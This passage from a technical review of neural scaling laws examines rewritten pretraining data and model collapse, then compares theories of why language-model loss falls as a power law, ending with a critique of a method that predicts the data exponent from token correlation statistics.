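where E₀, s, m, v and n are fitted constants. The first logarithm raises the floor as natural text becomes rarer, and the second lowers it as rewritten text becomes more common, so the lowest floor can lie at a mixture. Unlike QualityPajama, this law assumes that changing the mixture leaves both exponents alone.

Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute spent on rewriting, which earlier scaling studies had treated as free. A rewriter with M parameters takes about 2M operations to read a source token and 2M to write a new one, so the total is

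C = 6ND + 4MwD

With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters, rewriting a token takes 5.7 times as much compute as training a 200-million-parameter model on it, but only 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. This is why the best share rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. The formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studied how loss changes with the number of rewrites per document, using rewrites that averaged 708 tokens and source documents that averaged 1,243. With those lengths, the compute per rewritten token would be about 5.5M instead of 4M.

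To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations and then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times as much compute. Its loss was 1.1% below the forecast. The predicted share of 32% gave a loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, a unit that makes models with different tokenizers comparable. This was the lowest loss among the four shares they tried, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. The gain was about 7%, large enough to detect with a forecast error of 1.1%.

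However, this experiment is weak evidence about a shortage of text. Natural text was plentiful, and the rewriter had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including far more code than the natural text contained. A third of the average gain came from one test source, a collection of programming languages. On ordinary web pages from C4, training on natural text alone worked about as well (0.827 against 0.828). The rewriter probably passed on some of what it had learned from text that the new model never saw.

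The second experiment removes most of that help. Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on this text for one epoch, then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to rewrite. The compute budgets were equivalent to between 3 and 24 epochs of training on the natural text. With natural text alone, models began to overfit after three epochs. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest.

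A model can gain from training on rewrites by an equally capable model trained on the same documents. The rewrites state the same facts in different words, so the new model cannot lower its loss merely by memorising one wording. That would make rewriting a kind of regularisation, and part of the gain might then disappear with better regularisation of other kinds. Xu's strongly regularised models trained for 16 epochs without overfitting, despite having more parameters per unique token than these models, so three epochs seems early for overfitting to begin.

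The law also forecast losses well in this setting, though over a short range. When fitted to budgets of up to 18 epochs, it predicted the losses at 21 and 24 epochs to within 0.74% at the shares it selected. Those shares gave losses at most 1.14% higher than the best shares tried. The worst case was the 3-billion-parameter model, for which the law selected 47% and the best share was 71%. The budgets exclude the compute for training the rewriter, which equals one epoch, or a third of the smallest budget and 4% of the largest.

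Rewriting helps less when the source text is already good. Roberts and colleagues got a smaller gain when they started from DCLM, a different filtered collection, and Kang and colleagues measured their large speed-ups against unfiltered web pages. Some of the benefit of rewriting may be the same benefit that filtering provides.

### Model collapse

If models train on text from earlier models, each generation may inherit the mistakes of the last and lose some of the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues trace this idea, known as model collapse, to 2023 work by Shumailov and colleagues on models trained repeatedly on their own output. They also describe a stronger result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which a training set with as little as 1% synthetic text caused collapse in a model with 124 million parameters.

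Much depends on whether synthetic data replaces the real data or adds to it. A toy example shows why. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of an average, made from a sample of real measurements. The next model estimates the average from an equally large sample that the first one generated, and so on. If each sample replaces the one before, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, and after ten rounds the expected squared error is ten times that of the first model. If each new sample instead joins all the earlier ones, including the real measurements, the tenth sample is only a tenth of the pool and has a tenth of the influence. After n rounds, the expected squared error is

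1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first model. This is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow.

A language model is much more complicated than an average, and the 1% result suggests that keeping the real data may not always be enough. But the larger pretraining experiments look more like the second case. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration when they mixed rewritten pages with web text. Their synthetic textbooks raised the loss in some mixtures, which they regard as consistent with collapse. A simpler explanation is that textbooks differ from the test text. Models trained on one-third textbooks overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with collapse.

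All these pretraining experiments cover a single round, in which a model learns from text by one earlier model, so they cannot rule out slow damage over many generations. Developers also cannot always choose to add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it, because the web now contains machine-written pages. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to limit the amount of machine-written text in their data.

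### When altered data restores the original law

In molecular modelling, altering repeated data restored the scaling law for fresh data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained models to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. When they trained on 1% of their data for 100 epochs, the loss followed a power law in compute at first, then deviated from it as the model overfitted. They then altered the examples between epochs in ways that kept the answers correct, a form of data augmentation, and the power law held to the end. Its compute exponent was about 0.14, the same as for one epoch on the full dataset.

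Augmentation works so well here because rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it, so every rotated copy is a new and exactly correct example. Augmentation did not make the curve steeper than it was with fresh data, but building this rotational symmetry into the model did. The data exponent was 0.31 for a model with no built-in symmetry and 0.75 for the model with the most detailed treatment of rotation.

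Text has no symmetry of this kind. The nearest equivalent is a paraphrase, which may drop a fact or introduce an error. Nobody has shown that training on paraphrases for 100 epochs can keep a language model on the loss curve it would follow with fresh text. In theory, choosing the right examples could make loss fall faster than a power law, but the language experiments here still fit power laws.

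## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

Fits to a single set of Chinchilla runs gave data exponents from 0.28 to 0.45, and changing the text filter also changed the exponent. A theory that explained what sets the exponent could help settle such disagreements, but the proposed theories give different causes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, counts at least three distinct explanations. Most of the theories attribute the power law to a property of the data, such as its geometry, how its variation is divided among independent directions, or how often the things worth learning occur. Another attributes it to how models pack many features into few dimensions.

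### Exponents of 1

Some power laws have a simple statistical cause. Suppose a learner estimates a fixed set of probabilities by counting. After D samples, each estimate is off by about 1/√D. The excess loss grows with the square of these errors, so it falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, call this case variance-limited. They expect it whenever a model of fixed size trains on far more data than it has parameters, and they found exponents close to 1 in several kinds of small neural network. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls this scaling trivial.

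The data exponents of language models are well below 1. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) conjectures that such small exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn. Bahri and colleagues call this case resolution-limited, meaning that either data or parameters are the bottleneck and the other is effectively unlimited. The theories below concern this case, which includes the data exponent that matters when text runs short.

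### The geometry of the data

Data usually vary much less than their format allows. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but far fewer quantities, such as angle and lighting, account for most of the differences between photographs. The number of these quantities is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the data points lie on a d-dimensional surface called a manifold.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a network with N parameters cuts this surface into about N cells and approximates the right answer in each cell with a linear function. The sides of the cells then have a length of about N^(−1/d). Within a cell, a linear function misses a smooth one by an amount proportional to the square of the side, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error:

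L − E ∝ (N^(−1/d))^4 = N^(−4/d)

The model-size exponent a is therefore 4/d. If d is 4, sixteen times as many parameters halve the side of every cell and cut the reducible loss to a sixteenth. If d is 40, the same reduction takes about a trillion times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan think this is why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes.

Bahri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data. The distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also about 4/d.

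A forecaster must measure d to use the formula. Sharma and Kaplan measured it from the internal activations of trained networks by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 2^(−d), which is 1 in 4 for d = 2 and 1 in 1,024 for d = 10.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data by training networks to imitate other networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, and 4/a closely matched the measured dimension. They also predicted an exception when the target is a sum of separate functions. A network can learn each function separately, so only the function with the largest dimension should set the exponent. Experiments confirmed this.

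The theory did poorly on text. Kaplan's model-size exponent of 0.076 requires a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their method tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the true gap may be wider. Kaplan's formula also had no floor, meaning a loss that remains however large the model gets. Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data, which includes a floor and puts the exponent a at 0.348, would require a dimension of only about 11.

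Sharma and Kaplan regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with special structure is easier to learn than a generic one. Their measurement is consistent with that limit, but a forecaster who relied on 4/d would have expected much slower progress than Kaplan observed. They also measured a dimension of only about 7 for the tokens of one passage, which suggests that no single number describes the geometry of text.

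Sharma and Kaplan found a good match on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relationship between dimension and data exponent across several image collections. In their experiments, adding noise to the images changed the exponent considerably, while merging the categories into broader ones did not, which supports the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

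### Spectra

A linear model sums a fixed set of features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. One can recombine the features into independent directions and rank them by how much the data vary along each. These amounts of variation are called eigenvalues, and the full list is called the spectrum.

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+s)). A model that has seen D examples can learn roughly the D largest directions, and its remaining loss is the sum of the others:

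L − E ∝ Σ i^(−(1+s)) over i > D, which is about D^(−s)/s

The data exponent is s. Bahri and colleagues derive the same exponent for N, because a model with N parameters can represent only N directions. They confirmed both predictions with linear models on shrunken images of handwritten digits, whose spectrum they could measure directly.

This explanation overlaps with the geometric one. On a d-dimensional surface, a smooth model's eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where t measures the smoothness. If they fall exactly that fast, the loss exponent is t/d, so a higher dimension again means slower learning.

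Linear models are simple enough to solve, so researchers have used them to study more than a single exponent. Bordelon and colleagues (2020) split the error of kernel models, a related class with fixed features, into contributions from each direction. Lin and colleagues (2024) analysed limited data and limited model size together, and Paquette and colleagues (2024) worked out how best to divide compute. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that the Chinchilla form sometimes conflicts with the results of Paquette and colleagues. Maloney and colleagues (2022) showed that the power law stops holding if the spectrum ends. A forecaster could not foresee this from the straight part of the curve.

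The main objection is that these models have fixed features, whereas a language model learns its features during training. In their paper on the statistics of text, Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for language models. It is also unclear which spectrum to measure for a language model, since its features change between the start and end of training.

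### Frequency

A third group of theories starts from the fact that a few things are common and a great many are rare. Hutter's version is the simplest. Each example contains one item, such as a word, that has a fixed correct answer. The learner memorises answers, so it is right about every item it has seen and wrong about every other. Let the k-th most common item have probability

p_k ∝ k^(−(1+s))

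The chance that item k has not appeared in D samples is (1 − p_k)^D, and the chance that it comes next is p_k. The expected error is therefore

Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

The factor (1 − p_k)^D is about e^(−D × p_k). It is close to 0 for items much more common than 1 in D and close to 1 for items much rarer than that. The learner thus knows the items up to some rank K, where p_K is about 1/D. Solving for K gives

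K ∝ D^(1/(1+s))

The remaining error is roughly the total probability of all the rarer items:

Σ k^(−(1+s)) over k > K, which is about K^(−s)/s ∝ D^(−s/(1+s))

The data exponent is b = s/(1+s). If s = 1, the exponent is 0.5, so a hundred times the data cuts the error tenfold, from about 7% after 100 samples to 0.7% after 10,000. If s = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, close to Kaplan's 0.095. Hutter shows that the exponent is the same for most other measures of loss.

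Other frequency distributions produce different curves. If there are only m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. In this model, a small exponent therefore indicates many rare items.

#### Skills as items

A language model does much more than memorise words. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the words with quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a model has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law like Hutter's.

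If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number proportional to N, and the remaining loss falls as N^(−s). If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, Hutter's derivation applies again. The exponents are

a = s and b = s/(1+s)

so b = a/(1+a), and the data exponent is always the smaller one. Xu's SoftQ law for repeated text uses this relation.

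Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with s = 0.4. In each subtask, a network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, and learned common subtasks earlier than rare ones. The average loss still fell smoothly, roughly matching the predicted exponents of 0.40 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

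They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of quanta should fall with rank as k^(−1.08). The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that affected its parameters in similar ways, treating each group as a quantum. Many groups made sense, and the group sizes fell with rank roughly as k^(−1.24).

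Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so it agrees with the prediction. It would also agree with almost any other prediction, because slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to model-size exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. The target exponent was uncertain too, because Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia losses without a floor, and the exponent nearly doubled when Barkeshli and colleagues included one.

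The researchers consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. The loss on most individual tokens improved gradually as models grew, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta. The theory also treats quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) relaxes some of the theory's assumptions. It derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one, and its networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

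#### From word counts to loss

Words are much easier to count than skills. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/k. This is a problem for the derivation above because s would be about zero. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two collections of English text. These would make s slightly negative, and the formula for b would then give no sensible value.

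Enoch and Dohmatob studied this case with a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. They gave each of V tokens a random list of w numbers, so the width w limits how well the model can tell tokens apart, and measured the squared error in excess of that of a bigram model without this limit. With plenty of data, the excess depends on the Zipf exponent:

| Zipf exponent | Excess error as the width w grows |
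|---|---|
| Above 1 (1 + s) | Falls as w^(−s) |
| Exactly 1 | Falls as log(V/w) / log V |
| Below 1 | Hardly falls until w is a sizeable fraction of V |

The predictions closely matched experiments on both text collections. But only the first row gives a power law, and real text falls in the last row. If word frequencies do cause the power laws of large language models, they must do so differently than in this model, which uses a single token of context.

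Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reaches the loss through a chain of three steps:

- If item frequencies fall as k^(−(1+s)), the number of different items in the first D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+s)). Linguists call this Heaps' law. It is the same calculation as for K above, and Dębowski extends part of it to items that depend on one another.
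- If each new item also brings new information, the total unpredictability of a text contains a part that grows as D^(1/(1+s)), in addition to a part that grows in proportion to D. This is Hilberg's hypothesis. Dębowski proves the step for an idealised text in which each token states one fact about a fixed world, and later mentions of a fact never contradict earlier ones.
- The extra unpredictability per token then falls as D^(−s/(1+s)), and no model that has learned from D tokens can do better.

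The last step limits how fast the loss can fall, so b is at most s/(1+s) and a is at most s. Studies that compressed texts of up to billions of tokens put the exponent in Hilberg's hypothesis at about 0.8. That exponent equals 1/(1+s), so s is about 0.25, and the limits are about 0.20 for b and 0.25 for a.

Kaplan's exponents of 0.095 and 0.076 are well within both limits, but Hoffmann's published values of 0.28 and 0.34 exceed them. Either real text violates an assumption of the theory, or the value of 0.8 is too high for modern training sets, perhaps because the compression program missed patterns that language models learn.

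### Choosing the examples

The frequency theories assume that examples arrive at random, so a learner sees common items repeatedly before it encounters rare ones. In Hutter's model, a curator could reduce error faster by picking D examples that cover the D most common items once each. The error would then be proportional to D^(−s) instead of D^(−s/(1+s)). With s = 0.4, it would fall as D^(−0.40) instead of D^(−0.29).

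Error can fall faster than a power law when training examples are chosen carefully. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from no to yes. After D random examples, the point could still be anywhere in a gap whose length is about 1/D of the line. If the learner instead picks the middle of the gap each time, the gap halves with every example. After 20 examples, the gap is roughly 5 to 10% of the line if the learner picks at random, and about a millionth if it picks midpoints. According to the summary by Cagnetta and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) achieved faster-than-power-law improvement by curating data, in theory and in practice.

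This kind of curation skips redundant examples, so, like filtering, it helps less as text runs short. It also requires knowing which examples are informative, which is easy for points on a line but hard for web pages.

### Many features in few dimensions

A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token at each layer. A language model has to track far more features than that, so the features have to share dimensions, which is called superposition. According to Cagnetta and colleagues' summary, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that superposition can produce a power law even when the input features contain none.

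The geometry of high-dimensional spaces may explain why loss falls as a power law in model size. Two random directions in a w-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/w, so doubling a model's width w halves the interference between its features. If loss is proportional to this interference, it falls as 1/w. The number of parameters grows roughly as w² if depth stays constant and as w³ if depth grows in proportion to width, so the model-size exponent would be 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

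The second value is close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, but an argument this simple could easily match by accident. Testing it properly would require measuring the overlaps between features inside real models and checking whether they account for the loss. The argument also leaves out data, so developers cannot use it to estimate how much a shortage of text would hurt a model.

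### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for loss to follow one. They built a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link at random. In this data, all points are about equally common, and the influence of earlier steps decays exponentially. They then trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the next point.

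The loss fell as a power law anyway, with exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted to the data-scaling results had about 24 times the squared error of the power law. Counting how often each step occurs would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers learned more slowly than simple counting.

The researchers then made the sequences gradually more like language. They first generated text from a table of how often one token follows another in FineWeb-Edu, then generated it from one- and two-layer transformers they had trained on FineWeb-Edu, and finally used the real text. The last column below gives the value of b calculated from their measured a, using the relation b = a/(1+a) from the theory of quanta.

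| Training data | a | b | b predicted from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Text from the token-pair table | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The model-size exponent halved as the data became more complex, while the data exponent changed little after the second row. Fitting a power law to a loss curve therefore doesn't show that the data contain one. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause of the power law in loss. A larger model reaches a given loss in fewer steps, perhaps because good solutions become easier to find. They also say power laws may develop inside the model even when the data have none.

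The random walks are weaker evidence against the frequency theories than they appear. Hutter's model gives a power law with an exponent of 1 for data without a heavy tail, and the random walks' data exponent of 0.75 is not far below that. In a smaller network of about 1,000 points, the data exponent was 0.68, so this value may depend on the range of sizes tested. No experiment of this kind has produced an exponent as low as 0.1 from data without power laws. Many rare items in the data could still explain why language models learn so slowly.

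Conversely, data can contain a power law that has no effect on the exponent. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) generated sequences from an artificial grammar in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. Each symbol expands into several symbols at the level below, and the lowest level is the visible text. At each expansion, the grammar picks one of m possible rules. They set the frequency of the kth most common rule at one level proportional to k^(−(1+s)).

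When a network had to identify the top symbol from the text, its error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent, s/(1+s). When it had to predict the next token, which is what language models do, s affected only the details of the curve. The overall exponent came from the hierarchy. To learn the structure one level further up, a model needs about m² times as much data, and each level multiplies the remaining loss by some constant factor f. This gives

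b = log(1/f) / (2 × log m)

If m is 4 and each level halves the remaining loss, b is 0.25 regardless of how often each rule occurs. The same Zipf-like data can therefore have two different exponents, depending on the task.

### Several theories for one curve

All these theories can produce a power law, so a good fit to a loss curve does not show which one is right. Each also has a quantity, such as d or s, that is hard to measure in text, and setting it to match the observed exponent does not explain the exponent.

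Comparing the two exponents is a better test, because the unknown quantity drops out. The geometric and spectral theories predict that a = b, while the theory of quanta predicts that b = a/(1+a). Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data gives a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which are equal within the error. The theory of quanta would predict b = 0.26. But Hoffmann's unrounded constants for the same runs, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, are closer to the theory of quanta, which predicts b = 0.25. In Barkeshli's table, the measured b is between the two predictions in every row.

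Even this comparison assumes that the data alone determine the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on FineWeb-Edu with longer passages, larger batches and a different rule for adjusting the initial parameters and learning rates as models get wider. The model-size exponent fell from 0.50 to 0.35 and the data exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.51, which reversed their order. A theory that derives both exponents only from the text cannot explain this reversal, because the source of text was the same.

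The data exponent may also vary. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model size in the Chinchilla data, most of the exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The results also depended on which range of points they included. These runs could therefore support either a theory that predicts 0.35 or one that predicts 0.5.

A much harder test to pass by luck would be to measure the supposed cause in the text itself and calculate the exponent from it, without fitting anything to the loss curves. Cagnetta and colleagues attempted this in a 2026 paper.

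## Predicting the data exponent from the statistics of text

Nearby words in a text are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. A model trained on little text can learn which tokens go together at short range, but it cannot tell a real long-range connection from a coincidence. With more text, it can use tokens further back, which make the next token easier to predict. In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues argue that this effect sets the data exponent.

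### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart and subtracted the frequency expected by chance. In children's stories, for example, "time" appears three places after "once" far more often than chance would predict. The results for each distance form a table with a row for every first token and a column for every second token. With their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, each table has 67 million entries. They summarised each table by its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the strongest single pattern in it. This value falls with distance roughly as n^(−β).

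A limited amount of text hides weak patterns. A frequency estimated from U tokens is off by about 1/√U, so a model can detect a pattern only if it is stronger than that. The usable context, n*, is the distance at which the strongest pattern just equals the noise:

(n*)^(−β) ∝ U^(−1/2), so n* ∝ U^(1/(2β))

If β is 1, doubling the usable context takes four times as much text, because the correlation at twice the distance is half as strong and halving the noise takes four times as many examples.

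The other half of the theory concerns how much the extra context helps. Let H_n be the average penalty, in nats, of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. More context can never make a perfect predictor worse, so H_n falls towards a floor as n grows. The theory assumes that it falls as a power law:

H_n − E ∝ n^(−γ)

The floor is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context, so it plays the part of the irreducible loss E. If a model makes perfect use of everything within n* and no use of anything beyond it, its loss is H_n at n = n*. Substituting the usable context gives

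L − E ∝ (U^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = U^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent b is therefore γ/(2β). Loss falls faster with more text when context is very informative (large γ) and more slowly when long-range correlations are hard to detect (large β).

### The assumption of fast learning

Real models don't make perfect use of a token as soon as it comes within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues account for this by assuming that the shortfall at each distance shrinks as a power law with exponent δ, counted from the point at which that distance becomes usable. Summing the shortfalls over all distances within n* gives an overall data exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β).

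If δ is the larger exponent, the model learns to use the tokens within its reach faster than that reach grows, and the formula holds. If δ is smaller, the model can detect distant tokens well before it learns to use them. The loss then falls with exponent δ, which depends on the model as well as the text, so the statistics of text are not enough to forecast it.

The researchers tested the assumption on a small transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. They measured its loss when it could see only the n previous tokens, for n up to 12, and kept only the runs with at least ten times the text needed to bring distance n within reach. At every n, the loss approached its floor for that n faster than U^(−γ/(2β)). This supports the assumption for distances of up to a dozen tokens, about the length of a sentence. The experiment did not test whether a model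 learns as quickly from something said several pages earlier, which may take a different kind of understanding.

### Measuring β and γ

The second collection was WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the measured values and the part of each curve they came from.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Points used for β | 15 distances from 1 to 200 | 6 distances from 1 to 32 |
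| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Points used for γ | Contexts of 1 to 16 tokens | First three points of the curve |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For WikiText, for example, 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141.

Counting is enough to measure β but impractical for γ, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion three-token contexts, most of which never occur. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from trained models. They plotted the loss of the model trained on the most text against the number of previous tokens it could see, and used only the part of the curve where more training text no longer lowered the loss. For WikiText, that part was very short, so the central value of γ is based on three points.

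Other work suggests that β may not vary much. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports how the influence of a word on later predictions fades with distance in ten collections of text. The exponents averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.15. They describe influence as measured by trained models, whereas β describes the correlation between pairs of tokens, so they do not confirm the values of β. But if β is close to 1 in most human text, the data exponent is about γ/2, and it differs between collections mainly because of γ, which reflects how much context helps. In the two collections discussed above, γ already accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the predicted exponents on a logarithmic scale.

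### The trained models

Most of the models were GPT-2-type transformers with 98 million parameters. The researchers also trained models of 274 million and 600 million parameters on WikiText and several modelled on Meta's Llama on TinyStories. For each amount of text, they checked whether a larger model would do better and tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs, though less thoroughly for the largest amounts. The GPT-2-type models were trained for between 8 and 20 epochs, so each was trained on the same text many times. The slope of the loss curves should therefore be the data exponent.

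Besides the exponent, the theory predicts that the learning curves of loss against U for different context lengths n have the same shape but different scales. The amount of text needed to exploit a context grows as n^(2β), and the final loss shrinks as n^(−γ). On TinyStories, the curve for 16 tokens should look like the curve for 4 tokens with the amount of text multiplied by 11.5 and the loss by 0.64. Plotting n^γ × loss against U/n^(2β) should therefore put all the curves on top of one another.

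They did collapse onto nearly a single curve for the GPT-2-type models on both collections. Moving β outside its error range made the match visibly worse, but the match stayed good over a wide range of γ, especially on WikiText. The collapse is therefore better evidence for how usable context grows than for the value of γ.

The Llama-type models are an exception. Their curves matched best with a β of about 0.65, almost four standard errors below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the overall loss of these models still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the limited range of the data or to the architecture. Either explanation may be right, but the theory treats β as a property of the text, so a best value that changes with the model is a problem for the theory.

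The researchers measured the data exponent directly by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the lowest loss reached at each amount of text. They fitted the line to the first five points, then refitted it as they added more points one at a time.

| Data exponent | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
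| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | – |

The predicted and measured ranges overlap in every case, which is impressive for a formula with no constants adjusted to these curves. However, the measured TinyStories exponent falls as the fit includes more points, and the overlap is slight when all 12 are used. The theory predicts some flattening of the curve once the usable context approaches the longest passage the model can read, but a loss floor that was not subtracted would also flatten it.

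The measured ranges are 95% intervals, while the predicted ranges extend about one standard error either way, with nearly all of that error coming from β. A 95% interval for the prediction would run from about 0.16 to 0.21 for TinyStories and from 0.09 to 0.19 for WikiText. The WikiText result is therefore a weak test, because the interval is wide enough to include even Kaplan's exponent of 0.095, which was measured on different text.

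### A forecast for a thousand times more text

Suppose a developer has trained a model on WikiText and could get 1,000 times as much text of the same kind. With an exponent of 0.141, the reducible loss would fall to

1,000^(−0.141) = 0.38

or 38% of its former value. The stated error of ±0.025 gives a range of 32% to 45%, and the 95% interval a range of 27% to 53%. Halving the reducible loss would take about 140 times as much text. For TinyStories, with its higher exponent, it would take about 42 times as much.

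With 1,000 times as much text, the usable context would grow by a factor of 1,000^(1/(2 × 0.94)), or about 39. It reached a few tens of tokens in the experiments, about a sentence or two, so it would grow to roughly a thousand tokens. Extending it from 30 tokens to 100,000, which current models can read at once, would take about 4 million times as much text. If the theory still holds at that scale, a model with a long context window may not have been trained on enough text to use all of it.

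The forecast depends on correlations at distances that the fit did not cover. On WikiText, correlations decay according to one power law at short distances and a different one further out, and the β of 0.94 was fitted to the first 32 tokens. A thousandfold increase in text would extend the usable context well past that range. The data exponent would be 0.19 if β were 0.7 at those distances, and 0.11 if it were 1.2. A forecaster could at least measure the longer correlations beforehand by counting, without training any models.

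### How much of the forecast is free of fitting

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their formula as having no free parameters, which is accurate in the sense that they did not adjust β or γ to match the curve of loss against the amount of training text. But γ comes from the same kind of model whose learning curve the formula predicts. The argument is not circular, because γ measures how the loss changes with context length, while the learning curve measures how it changes with the amount of text. Still, the same error can affect both, because a model that makes poor use of longer contexts would give a misleading γ and an unusual learning curve.

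The researchers took γ from the model trained on the most text, then compared the prediction with a learning curve that extended up to such models, so they were explaining a curve that had already been measured. To forecast one, they would have to measure γ on small amounts of text, predict the loss for much larger amounts and only then train the larger models. OpenAI followed this order when it predicted GPT-4's loss, though it used a fitted law.

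They also chose which parts of the curves to fit. They left out a bump in the correlations at about 10 tokens and the second stage of the WikiText decay, and they used three points for one γ and 16 tokens of context for the other. They give sensible reasons for these choices, and the theory is meant to describe only the broad trend. Still, choosing a range gives the forecaster some of the same freedom as fitting a constant.

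A developer who wants a loss in nats still has to fit B and E to training runs. Fixing b in advance should make that fit easier, because the trade-off between b and E made the Chinchilla constants so uncertain. No one appears to have tried fitting B and E with a predicted b yet.

A change of text may also require new measurements. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes two other exponents of text entropy, which stayed about the same across collections of human writing but rose steadily in text from successive GPT models. For GPT-5, they were well above the human values. These exponents are not the β and γ of this theory, but the findings suggest that a forecaster should not assume that rewritten or synthetic text has the same statistics as the original.

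### The floor, and a comparison with Chinchilla

The predicted exponents of 0.141 and 0.185 are far below the Chinchilla estimates of 0.28 to 0.45. Much of this gap could come from different treatments of the floor. Cagnetta and colleagues include a floor in their derivation, but they measured both γ and the data exponent by fitting power laws to the whole loss, whereas the Chinchilla form first subtracts the floor, E.

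On logarithmic scales, the slope of the whole loss is only

b × (L − E)/L

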